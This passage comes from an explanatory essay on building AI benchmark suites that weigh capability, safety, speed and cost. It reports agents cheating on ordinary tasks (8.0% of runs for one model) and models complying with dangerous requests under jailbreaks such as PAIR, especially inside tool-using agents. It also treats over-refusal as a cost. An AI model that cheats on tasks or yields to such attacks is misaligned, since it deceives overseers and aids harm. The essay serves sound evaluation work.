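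This weighting suits the choice of harms, but it partly brings back the problem that pairing is meant to solve. If a designer used an ordinary average with two-thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67. A model that handled two-thirds of both kinds of request correctly would get the same score, even though only this model would be useful for any work. Artificial Analysis also charts the refusal rate separately, and anyone copying the design should publish the compliance rate too.

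Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models on its own machines without the safety filters that a company might add. This imitates what a determined person could do with each kind of model. As a result, the index compares whole services with bare models, and a company that puts a filter around an open model will have a safer system than the model's score suggests.

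The index deliberately leaves out many risks. Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA, Microsoft and others on a list of five risk areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias. It has postponed bias and manipulation because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It has also left sexual images made without consent and harmful use of tools by agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) for later versions. A high score is therefore evidence that a model refuses the gravest requests, but a bank can learn very little from it about whether the model will treat loan applicants fairly.

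These omissions can change a score substantially. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A suite that tested only misinformation would make the average model look almost perfectly safe, while one that weighted these two domains equally would score it at 60%.

A suite for agents needs to test whether they cheat on ordinary tasks, alongside paired requests, because refusal tests are not enough for a system that acts by itself. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, includes such a test in its public record of safety results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test runs each agent through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which it cheated, which was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Nobody had asked the model to do anything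 harmful, so a count of refusals would have missed the cheating.

### Testing refusals under attack

People seeking harmful help often disguise their requests, so a suite should also test whether a model still refuses when someone tries to get around its safeguards. The usual method is to apply known jailbreak techniques to a fixed set of harmful requests and compare the results with those for the plain versions. Gray Swan tests single messages and longer conversations, using attacks that people devised in its public competitions, and reports the chance that a safeguard fails within one attempt.

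Adding attacks can also make a saturated test useful again. The HarmBench results that Stanford AIMS Lab lists come from plain requests, whereas the original benchmark applies 16 attack methods. When Kaiyom and colleagues added jailbreaks to HarmBench, some models' scores fell much more than others'.

Designers have to report which kinds of attack a suite used and how many attempts it allowed, since a safeguard that usually stops a single attempt may fail by the twentieth. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success (Gray Swan's figure for Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons), an attacker with 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only illustrative, but a low success rate for one attempt doesn't mean that a persistent attacker will fail. Designers should also replace the attacks regularly, because developers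 can train models against known ones. Designers can publish the types of attack and the results while keeping the working prompts private.

### Why safety suites rank models differently

Two safety suites can rank the same models differently. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small open models (124 million to 4 billion weights) on five popular suites. Google's Gemma 2-2B IT did well on HarmBench, BBQ and AirBench, whose 5,694 prompts are based on regulations and company policies. But Llama 3.2 Instruct led on Simple Safety Tests, which has only 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts. On AirBench, two smaller versions of the old model GPT-2 scored as safer than the larger ones.

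Different suites cover different harms, so some disagreement between them is reasonable. But Shaik and colleagues trace much of it to replies that are neither harmful nor a clear refusal. The scoring they used gives a harmful reply 0, a safe one 1 and an unclear one 0.5. Small models often fail to follow a complicated prompt and write something irrelevant, which the judge (another language model) marks as unclear. The 0.5 then enters the safety average even though the reply shows only that the model couldn't follow the prompt.

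Two invented models show why this matters. The first writes nonsense in reply to 60 of 100 harmful requests and refuses the other 40. The second refuses 75 and helps with 25, so it scores 0.75. If the tester gives unclear replies half credit, the first model scores 0.70 and ranks lower, although it never helped anyone do harm. If the tester leaves out unclear replies, it scores 1.00 and ranks higher. If the tester counts them as failures, it scores only 0.40. Shaik and colleagues found that reasonable choices of this kind significantly changed the ranking of their 26 models, even though the replies stayed the same.

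Problems with answer format can have the same effect. BBQ asks models to pick an option by its letter. One small model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B, often began with a word such as "Okay" instead, and its accuracy was close to zero. A reader could easily have mistaken that score for severe social bias.

Larger models write nonsense less often, so the problem is probably smaller for the systems that most companies buy, but it matters a great deal for small models that run on phones and laptops. Reynolds argues that, for any model, a score that records only "refused" or "answered" can't show whether the model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused. A suite should at least report the shares of harmful, safe and unclear replies separately. If many replies are unclear, the suite shouldn't rank the models on that test.

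### Speed and cost

Performance looks easier to measure, but the common measures describe different things:

- Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the reply.
- Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives after that.
- Completion time is the wait for the whole reply or task.
- Throughput is the number of tokens or requests that the system handles per second across all its users.
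- Cost per task is the average cost of one attempt at a task.
- Cost per success is the average cost of one correctly completed task.

These measures often favour different systems. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* had a different leader in each column. Claude Opus 5 was the most capable model. Mercury 2 had the highest output speed, at 939 tokens per second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the shortest delay, at 0.35 seconds. Devstral 2 was among the cheapest, with a listed price of zero. The provider set that price as a commercial decision, so it is a poor guide to what the model costs to run.

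For a simple reply, completion time is roughly the time to first token plus the number of tokens divided by the output speed. Suppose system X starts after 0.35 seconds and writes 100 tokens per second, while Y starts after 2 seconds and writes 400. A 50-token reply takes X about 0.9 seconds and Y about 2.1. A 1,000-token reply takes X about 10.4 seconds and Y 4.5. Y is faster for replies longer than 220 tokens, so the choice between the systems depends on the expected reply length.

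Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If time to first token counts reasoning tokens, a system can score very well on it and still keep its user waiting a minute for the answer. A suite should therefore measure the time to the first token of the answer, or the time to completion.

Throughput can conflict with the speed each user sees. Suppose a server generates 100 tokens per second for a single user, but only 40 per second for each of 50 simultaneous users. Serving all 50 raises throughput from 100 to 2,000 tokens per second, but each user's reply arrives at less than half the speed. A company that processes documents overnight wants the higher throughput, while one that runs a voice assistant should care more about the speed for each user.

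Cost causes the most confusion because providers advertise a price per million tokens, but models use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. The example below uses two invented models and includes only the tokens they write.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens used per task | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.06 | $0.04 |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60% | 80% |
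| Cost per success | $0.10 | $0.05 |

P's price per token is a fifth of Q's, but P costs 50% more per task and twice as much per success. The cost per success is the cost per task divided by the success rate, which assumes that someone notices each failure and tries again, with the same chance of success each time. Checking often costs more than the tokens. If a person spends a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, the price of tokens hardly matters, and the cost per success is about $1.77 for P and $1.30 for Q.

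A cost calculation has to include more than the tokens a model writes. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* adds up the cost of input, reasoning and answer tokens, plus the charges for storing and reusing text that appears in many requests, such as a long set of instructions. It divides the total for each evaluation in the Intelligence Index by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the index's weights. The company also publishes the time and the number of output tokens per task, which help explain why one model costs more than another.

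Among the models in the Decision Index, the cost of a million tasks ranges from $14 for Celeris-1.1 Decision to $859 for Clef. Drex Max v1.1 has the highest score and costs $102, so Clef is not on the Pareto front for score and cost.

Cost per success is the most useful of these figures for many buyers, but it depends on the success rate, which the capability axis already measures. Using it in a composite score would therefore reward a more capable model twice. A suite that combines the axes should use cost per task for performance, and can report cost per success alongside the total.

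### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

The same double counting can happen between capability and safety, where it is harder to spot. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for it in *Safetywashing* (2024), using models of the time. They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 benchmarks, such as MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models.

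They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman correlation to measure how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that two rankings are identical, and 0% means that they are unrelated. They treated any correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

Two tests of "alignment", here meaning how well a model's replies match what people prefer, correlated highly with capability (78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies). The amount of computing used to train a model predicted both about equally well. A developer could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They found it hard to predict which safety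 benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommended that makers of safety benchmarks report the correlation.

Few people would now use either test to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so these two results provide little evidence about paired refusal tests. A high correlation doesn't prove that a test is worthless. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, a hospital benefits from that whatever the cause. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, because random scores would also have a low correlation.

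Shaik and colleagues later showed that poor ability also affects the safety scores of small models, because judges can't classify muddled replies. The correlations from 2024 describe models that have long been superseded, so a designer should calculate new ones for the systems under test. Artificial Analysis makes a start by charting its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index.

A safety test that tracks capability gives capability more weight in a composite score than the designer intended. Suppose each axis has a third of the total, and safety is the average of a refusal test and a second test that rises and falls point for point with capability. The second test carries a sixth of the total, so capability effectively has half the weight and refusals have only a sixth. One extra point of capability then offsets a three-point loss on refusals. No real test tracks capability perfectly,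 so the effect would be smaller, but in the same direction. The designer can drop the test, move it to the capability axis, or keep it and reduce its weight.

### Tests that could sit on two axes

Some qualities fit more than one axis, and either placement is defensible as long as the suite counts each result once. Artificial Analysis treats avoiding made-up answers as capability by counting it towards its Intelligence Index, while Kadadekar's study of compressed models treated truthfulness as safety. Scale AI tested whether a model ignores planted instructions meant to make it waste tokens, and training raised Bolt's success rate from 47% to 93%. This is a safety result because the instructions are an attack, but it also fits the performance axis because the attack worsens speed and cost.

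Skill at cyberattack is the hardest case, because it is unclear whether it should raise or lower a model's score. Security teams and criminals both want a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. A suite can count that skill as a capability, which raises a better model's score, or as a hazard, which lowers it. If a suite did both with equal weights, the two would cancel out and the total would contain no information about the skill.

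The Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September, explicitly measures capability. Its three evaluations test whether models can find weaknesses in source code, reproduce them and repair them without breaking the program. None requires a working attack, but finding and reproducing a weakness is also the first part of an attacker's work, so a high score is partly a cause for concern.

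The company also reports safety blocks separately from successes. A block means that a safeguard stopped the work, not that the model tried to repair a program and failed. A security team can't use the system for that task in either case, but special access from the provider may remove a block. A suite that counted blocks as both failures on the capability axis and over-refusals on the safety axis would penalise the system twice for one event.

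A suite should therefore state in advance which axis each cyber test belongs to and whether a high score is good or bad. A workable rule is to count success at defensive tasks as capability and refusal of attack requests as safety, testing refusal alongside harmless security questions. The suite should report separately, outside the composite, how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, because a buyer may need to restrict access to a very skilled model no matter how reliably it refuses attack requests.

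## Testing the system that users get

All three scores should come from a single configuration that users can get. Teams easily break this rule because many current models let the customer choose how much they reason before answering. Whoever tests capability picks the highest setting, whoever tests safety leaves the filters on, and whoever works out the cost uses the cheap default. The table shows invented results for one model.

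| Setting | Tasks solved | Harmful requests refused | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort, filter off | 55% | 82% | $0.02 |
| Low effort, filter on | 54% | 96% | $0.03 |
| High effort, filter off | 78% | 85% | $0.30 |
| High effort, filter on | 76% | 97% | $0.31 |

An advertisement could take the best figure from each column: 78% of tasks solved, 97% of harmful requests refused and two cents per task. Each figure is correct, but no single setting achieves all three. A customer who wanted that refusal rate and nearly that success rate would pay 31 cents per task, about fifteen times the advertised cost. A suite can cover several settings if it reports all three scores for each one in a separate row.

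### What to fix and record

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes a provider can make to a live system into three layers: the model itself, the software around it (such as instructions, filters and tools), and the surface through which people reach it, such as a chatbot or a developer interface. A test record has to cover all three. The example below is for an invented customer-service assistant that runs on a real open model.

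| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | GLM-5.3-Flash, revision 46a050b |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit weights |
| Provider and region | Provider A, standard tier, eastern US |
| Route | Developer interface, as used by the company's website |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Version 12, full text on file |
| Filters | Version 3, on for prompts and replies |
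| Tools | Order lookup and refunds, release 2.4 |
| Reasoning effort and randomness | High effort, temperature 1.0 |
| Limits | 64,000 output tokens, 120-second timeout |
| Load during speed tests | 20 simultaneous users |
| Tests | Suite version 1.3, judge model and version on file |
| Dates and repeats | 1–3 December 2026; 3 runs for capability, 5 for safety |

A product name alone doesn't identify the version. All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study offer dated version names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on a fixed version. Only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently points to. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's choice of words less random, so one version gives steadier answers, but it doesn't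 stop the provider from replacing that version.

Tools belong in the record because the software that connects them to a model can weaken the model's refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared models on their own with the same models inside scientific agents. One of its attacks, PAIR, automatically rewords a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. PAIR succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 alone and 60% of the time against the same model inside either of two chemistry agents. Safety fell in some agents that improved a model's accuracy on science questions and in some that reduced it, so a capability test would not have revealed the drop in safety.

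*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Cartagena and Teixeira, which found that leading models refuse a harmful request much less often when it arrives through a tool call than in conversation. Testing refusals in a chat window therefore can't replace testing the agent that a company plans to deploy.

### One model, many providers

Anyone with enough hardware can host an open model, so a customer can often choose between twenty or more endpoints for it. An endpoint is one provider's live service for one model. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published in November, measures how much of a model's accuracy each endpoint preserves. The company first runs the official weights on its own machines as a reference. It then gives the reference and every endpoint the same three tests:

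- BFCL-500 has 500 tasks in which the model must call other software correctly. Each endpoint does them three times.
- HLE-250 has 250 hard academic questions, which each endpoint answers ten times.
- AA-LCR-25 has 25 questions that each require about 100,000 tokens of reading. Each endpoint answers them 25 times.

The company expresses each result as a percentage of the reference's and averages the three percentages. It counts an endpoint as below the reference only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 100%. Of the 103 endpoints, 24 were below the reference. Only two or three would fall below by chance, so most of the shortfalls are probably real. All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were in line with the reference, but 10 of the 26 for GLM-5.3 were not, and the worst of them had 67.2% of the reference's accuracy.

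Providers can make a model less accurate when they make it faster or cheaper to serve. They quantize its weights, rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chips, and cap the length of replies to free the server sooner for other customers. A cap can greatly reduce the accuracy of a model that reasons at length. One GLM-5.3 endpoint capped replies at 16,384 tokens, which cut off long reasoning before the model had answered. The endpoint scored 7.6% on HLE-250, against 63.6% for the reference. Two endpoints for the related GLM-5.3 Flash didn't cut replies off, but they produced about 30% fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same requested setting and scored about seven points lower.

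Other losses come from bugs. Two of the five endpoints for Muse Spark Open returned booking IDs as numbers where the software expected text. They scored about 50% on tool calling, compared with 59.1% for the reference.

It is less clear how much accuracy providers lose by lowering precision. All three GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints with 4-bit weights were in line with the 8-bit reference. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) attribute much larger losses to lower precision. They tested 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, and the six "turbo" or 8-bit versions averaged nine points lower on a mathematics test than the 13 they class as 16-bit. But that model's official release already stores much of the network in a 4-bit format, according to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, so 8-bit rounding alone is a doubtful explanation. The six cheaper versions may also have differed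 in other ways.

Gao and colleagues reported that providers of a model with the same name ranged in output speed from 248 to 2,988 tokens per second, and in price from $0.20 to $0.65 per million tokens. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also found wide differences in speed between providers, and the model developer's own service was not always the fastest.

The Endpoint Accuracy Index has limits as a guide for buyers. The GLM-5.3 endpoint that scored 7.6% on HLE-250 would still get about 71 overall if it matched the reference on the other two tests, so buyers should look at the three results separately. The company also tests every endpoint at its highest reasoning setting, which may not be the one a buyer pays for. None of the three tests measures safety. Quantization can reduce refusals while leaving accuracy intact, so an endpoint that matches the reference still needs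 separate safety tests.

### What a safety score describes

The configuration matters even more when a ranking compares different kinds of system. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis tests closed models as whole services but open models without filters. A bank choosing between a closed service and an open model behind its own filter would therefore learn little from comparing the two scores, and should retest the open model with the filter on.

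*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report safety results both with and without their safeguards. It tested two since-replaced OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both answered 70–75% of questions about dangerous chemistry correctly. When the testers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Companies need both results because the compliance rate measures what users can get from the model today, while the knowledge score gives some idea of what they could get if the safeguards failed.

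Ordinary customers can't turn off the filters in a closed service, so they can't always tell whether the model or the software around it refused. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models from several providers identical prompts about biological research, and refusal rates differed by as much as 94.5 percentage points. Most of the difference came from models on Anthropic's developer service. Nearly all of their refusals carried the same reason code, so the paper attributes the difference to the service rather than to the models' weights. Buyers might see different results if they used the same models through another service.

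Testing through a developer interface also led to a dispute over chatbots' answers to US voting questions. NPR (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, described a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web.

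If so, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. But the web products were changing during October. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced in mid-October that Claude would draw on official voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. ChatGPT had the same source built in by 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Someone who asked about a registration deadline on 5 October and again on 25 October may have used two different systems under one name. To settle such a dispute, testers would need to ask the same questions through both routes on the same days and publish both error rates.

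In 2024, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported a test in which about half of the models' answers to voting questions were inaccurate. The testers had used developer interfaces and conceded that the web versions might answer differently. Meta called the analysis "meaningless", which goes too far because other companies build their products on those interfaces. But to find out what voters see, testers should use the app that voters use.

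### How many times to run each test

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the score from a single run depends partly on luck. Repeats help most when a test has few questions. In its capability suite, Artificial Analysis runs a test of 3,000 questions once and a test of 40 problems five times. When it raised the repeats on AA-LCR-25 from 10 to 25, the average margin of error shrank from 4.7 points to 2.6. The usual square-root rule gives 3.0 (4.7 divided by the square root of 2.5), and the extra improvement may have come from better grading, which the company introduced too. More repeats make the score on those 25 questions more precise, but they can't show whether the questions represent a buyer's documents.

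In safety tests, repeating each request also reveals failures that a single run would miss. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open models 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). The models worked as agents in a sealed test environment and were given each request five times. On average, they complied in about 15% of runs but complied at least once with 28.8% of the requests. For the most compliant model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the two figures were 44.2% and 68.3%.

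If every run had been an independent draw with a 44.2% chance of compliance, MiniMax's model would have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests. The actual figure is much lower because the model complied repeatedly with some requests and consistently refused others. A suite should therefore report both the average rate and the share of requests that succeeded at least once, since neither can be calculated from the other. Arena also found runs in which a model refused only after starting the task, so testers should check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

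Speed tests need repeated requests because users notice the slow replies. Gao and colleagues send 50 requests from each region and report the slowest 5% and 1% alongside the median. Among the gpt-oss-120b endpoints, the median wait for the first token was at most 0.36 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests took up to 1.2 seconds.

### Silent updates and when to retest

A benchmark result can go out of date without any announcement. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case from 2023 in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June, under the same version name. A change in formatting could cause such a fall without any loss of programming skill, but it would still break a product that ran the code automatically.

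Customers can watch for such changes cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that asks a model for a single token every hour and records the probabilities the model assigns to the possible choices. A lasting shift suggests that the provider has changed something. At GPT-4.1's prices, this costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two earlier methods. Over more than four months, the monitor flagged 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints, and 34 of them affected open models. A host can change how it runs an open model even though the published weights stay the same.

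The monitor works only where a provider reveals these probabilities. It can't tell whether a change made the system better or worse, and it could easily miss a change to a separate filter. An alarm is therefore a reason to run tests, and silence is not a reason to skip them forever. A workable schedule might look like this:

| Event | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model version, precision or provider | Full suite |
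| New system prompt, filter or tool | Safety tests with their harmless twins, the affected tasks, and speed |
| Monitor raises an alarm | Short check on all three axes, then the full suite if results have moved |
| Three months without a known change | Short check with new attacks |

The new voting information in Claude and ChatGPT belongs in the second row. It calls for a new test of voting questions and, because looking something up takes time, a new test of speed. It probably doesn't call for a new mathematics test.

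Customers can test a new version of a model before switching if the provider lets them stay on a fixed one. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic checks that block an update until it meets the customer's standards. Results from before a launch may not apply to the model users get, because a later version may behave differently from the one tested. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of an Anthropic model.

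### A plan for a limited budget

Testing every configuration of a deployed system can take too many requests to be practical. Three model versions, three levels of effort, two filter settings, four providers and two system prompts make 144 configurations. If the full suite takes 4,000 requests, testing them all would take 576,000, and many would have to be repeated after the next update.

The objection is right about testing everything, but most of those configurations will never have a user. Suppose a company uses or is seriously considering 12 of them. It could proceed as follows:

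1. Run the full suite on the configuration that will serve the most people, and on the one most likely to do harm, such as the version with the lowest precision, the weakest filter and the most tools.
2. Run a short check on the other ten, with 200 harmful requests, 100 harmless twins and 100 ordinary tasks from the full suite, and time every reply.
3. Run the full suite on any configuration whose results differ clearly from those of the main one.

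If two of the ten need the full suite, the plan takes 20,000 requests instead of 48,000. However, the short check will miss small differences. With 200 harmful requests, a fall in refusals from 95% to 85% would usually stand out, but a fall to 92% could easily be mistaken for chance variation. A company that can't tolerate a three-point fall needs a longer check.

Share of traffic is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake can do. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), only about 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app concern elections or voting, yet a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. A rarely used configuration that can issue refunds or change medical records should get the full suite before a popular one that only drafts emails. If the company lacks the resources to test a configuration, it should leave that row of the results blank instead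 of copying the scores of a similar system.

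## Putting the scores on a common scale

Once the tests have run, a team has results such as 80% of tasks solved, 97% of harmful requests refused, 10 seconds per reply and five cents per task. It can't simply add or subtract these numbers, because the result would depend on the units. Suppose system X solves 80% of tasks and takes 10 seconds per task, while Y solves 76% and takes 5. If the team subtracts the seconds from the percentages, Y wins by 71 to 70. If it measures time in minutes instead, X wins by 79.8 to 75.9.

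People who build indices for comparing countries have the same problem, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) tells them to convert their data to a common scale before adding it up. Domínguez-Torreiro (2023), in *Step 4. Normalisation*, gives two more reasons to do so. High numbers are good on some measures and bad on others, and a measure that varies a lot can have too much influence on the total. Designers of a benchmark suite can choose from several methods of conversion.

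| Method | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | (score − low end) ÷ (high end − low end) | Going from the low end to the high end is worth the same on every axis |
| Standard score | (score − average) ÷ standard deviation | One standard deviation (a measure of spread) is worth the same on every axis |
| Ratio to a reference | score ÷ reference system's score | The reference is a sensible yardstick, and ratios matter more than differences |
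| Win rate | share of other models beaten, averaged over the tests | Only the order matters, not the size of the gaps |
| Item response theory | predicted score = S-curve of slope × (ability − difficulty) | One underlying ability explains the results on all the tests |

For measures such as cost, where lower is better, min-max scaling uses (high end − score) on top.

### How a fourth model can reverse the order

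Min-max scaling maps a chosen low score to 0 and a chosen high score to 1, so the scaled results depend on which two scores are chosen. One option is to take them from the models under test. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, gives the best model in each competition a 1 and the worst a 0.

From here on, the example uses three new invented systems, A, B and C. The table lists their capability, safety and performance scores in that order. Each total is the plain average of the three scaled scores.

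| System | Scores | Scaled without D | Total without D | Scaled with D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.50, 0.90 | 1.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.667 | 1.00, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.80, 0.78, 0.70 | 0.54, 0.62, 0.29 | 0.482 | 0.85, 0.62, 0.75 | 0.742 |
| C | 0.66, 0.95, 0.62 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.333 | 0.68, 1.00, 0.65 | 0.778 |
| D | 0.10, 0.50, 0.10 | – | – | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.000 |

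Without D, capability runs from 0.66 to 0.92, so B's scaled capability is (0.80 − 0.66) ÷ (0.92 − 0.66), or 0.54. A comes first and C last.

D beats none of the others on any axis, so nobody choosing between A, B and C would consider it. But adding it lowers the bottom of the capability scale from 0.66 to 0.10 and the bottom of the performance scale from 0.62 to 0.10. C was at the bottom of both scales and is now about two-thirds of the way up. The bottom of the safety scale was already 0.50, so A's weakness there lowers its overall score as much as before. C now ranks first and A last, and anyone who wanted C to win could have produced this result by entering a bad enough model.

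Standard scores have the same weakness, because the average and the standard deviation also depend on which models are included. Adding D changes the totals for A, B and C from 0.41, −0.03 and −0.39 to 0.36, 0.50 and 0.55, which reverses their order. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) credits Belton and Gear with showing in 1983 that adding an irrelevant option can reverse a ranking in a decision method that compares options in pairs.

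### Fixing the end points in advance

The solution is to choose the end points before testing and keep them whatever the models score. If the ends are 0 and 1 on all three axes, A, B and C total 0.773, 0.760 and 0.743. D totals 0.233, and including it doesn't change the other totals. *Socio-Foundation* (2026), which scores models on how well they simulate people, sets its end points this way.

The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, and has scored each between a fixed minimum and maximum since UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994). UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give a reason for each limit. The minimum life expectancy is 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one, and the maximum is 85 because that is a realistic target. Benin's life expectancy of 60.8 years therefore scores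 (60.8 − 20) ÷ (85 − 20), or 0.628, regardless of other countries' figures. The limits can be revised, and the minimum life expectancy in the 1994 report was 25. A benchmark suite that revises its limits should also recalculate its old results.

Even when the end points are fixed, where the designer puts them can decide which model wins. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, written for a leaderboard of open models, sets zero at the score a model would get by guessing. On four-option questions that is 25%, so a model with 40% right gets (40 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 20 out of 100. A designer could reasonably do the same for safety. If the safety score gives equal weight to harmful requests refused and harmless requests answered, a model that refuses everything gets 0.50, and zero could go there. A, B and C would then total 0.607, 0.687 and 0.727, and C would win. In both versions, adding D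 leaves the totals for A, B and C unchanged. The designer needs to settle each end point and the reason for it before seeing any results, and to publish both.

Speed and cost have no natural maximum, so the designer also has to decide how to score values beyond the ends of the scale. The Human Development Index ignores income above $75,000 per person. A suite could likewise give no extra credit for replies faster than users can read, so that a very fast system couldn't make up for poor safety with excess speed.

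Cost can be scored on an ordinary scale or a logarithmic one, where equal ratios count as equal steps. UNDP uses the logarithm of income because each extra dollar does less for people than the one before. The highest-scoring model in Artificial Analysis's Decision Index costs $102 per million tasks. With the index's extremes of $14 and $859 as the ends, its cost score is 0.90 on an ordinary scale and 0.52 on a logarithmic one. The ordinary scale suits a buyer with a fixed number of tasks, because equal differences in score reflect equal differences in spending. The logarithmic scale better separates cheap models from very cheap ones, which matters more to a buyer who would run far more tasks if the price were low enough.

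### Grading against a reference system

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades the safety of chatbots relative to a reference. Its benchmark sends each chatbot thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and calculates the percentage of replies that violate its rules. According to *AILuminate* (2025), it then divides this percentage by the reference's. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", above 0.5 and up to 1.5 earns "Good", above 1.5 but below 3 earns "Fair", and 3 or more earns "Poor". "Excellent" requires at most 0.1% violations, regardless of the reference's percentage.

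MLCommons takes the two safest systems that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse result of the two as the reference. At least two such systems therefore always get "Good" or better, and the standard rises as small open models improve. The table shows what would happen to three invented systems if the reference's violation rate fell from 2% to 1%.

| Violating replies | Grade when the reference has 2% | Grade when the reference has 1% |
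|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | Very Good | Good |
| 2.5% | Good | Fair |
| 5.0% | Fair | Poor |

Grading against a reference helps a buyer who wants to know whether a system is competitive this year, but a company that wants to know whether its own system has become less safe needs the percentages. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* also warns that a good grade means only that a system's risk within the tested hazards is no higher than the reference's, not that the system is "risk free". Of its first 15 published results, for models since superseded, none was "Excellent", four were "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor".

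Ratios help when the judge makes mistakes. The AILuminate judge is a group of language models tuned to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe replies. MLCommons points out that the same bias affects the reference, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. Some error remains, though, and it penalizes the safest systems most. Suppose 1% of the reference's replies and 0.2% of a system's replies are truly unsafe, a ratio of 0.2. If the judge catches all of these but also flags 1% of safe replies, the measured rates are about 2.0% and 1.2%. The ratio becomes 0.6, and the system gets "Good" instead of "Very Good".

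### Win rates and a single underlying ability

A win rate avoids end points. For each test, the team counts the share of other models that a model beats, then averages these shares across the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that units and extreme scores then no longer matter. However, win rates also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. A, B and C have win rates of 0.667, 0.5 and 0.333, and A would keep its 0.667 whether its safety score was 0.77 or 0.05. This makes win rates a poor choice for an axis on which some scores are unacceptable. Adding a model can change the order here too, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found for Elo ratings, which also rest on head-to-head comparisons.

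Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare pupils who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to language models. They give each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and predict

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one three units above should score 95%. A computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The benchmarks that models had in common were enough to place all the models on one scale, which a plain average could not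 have done.

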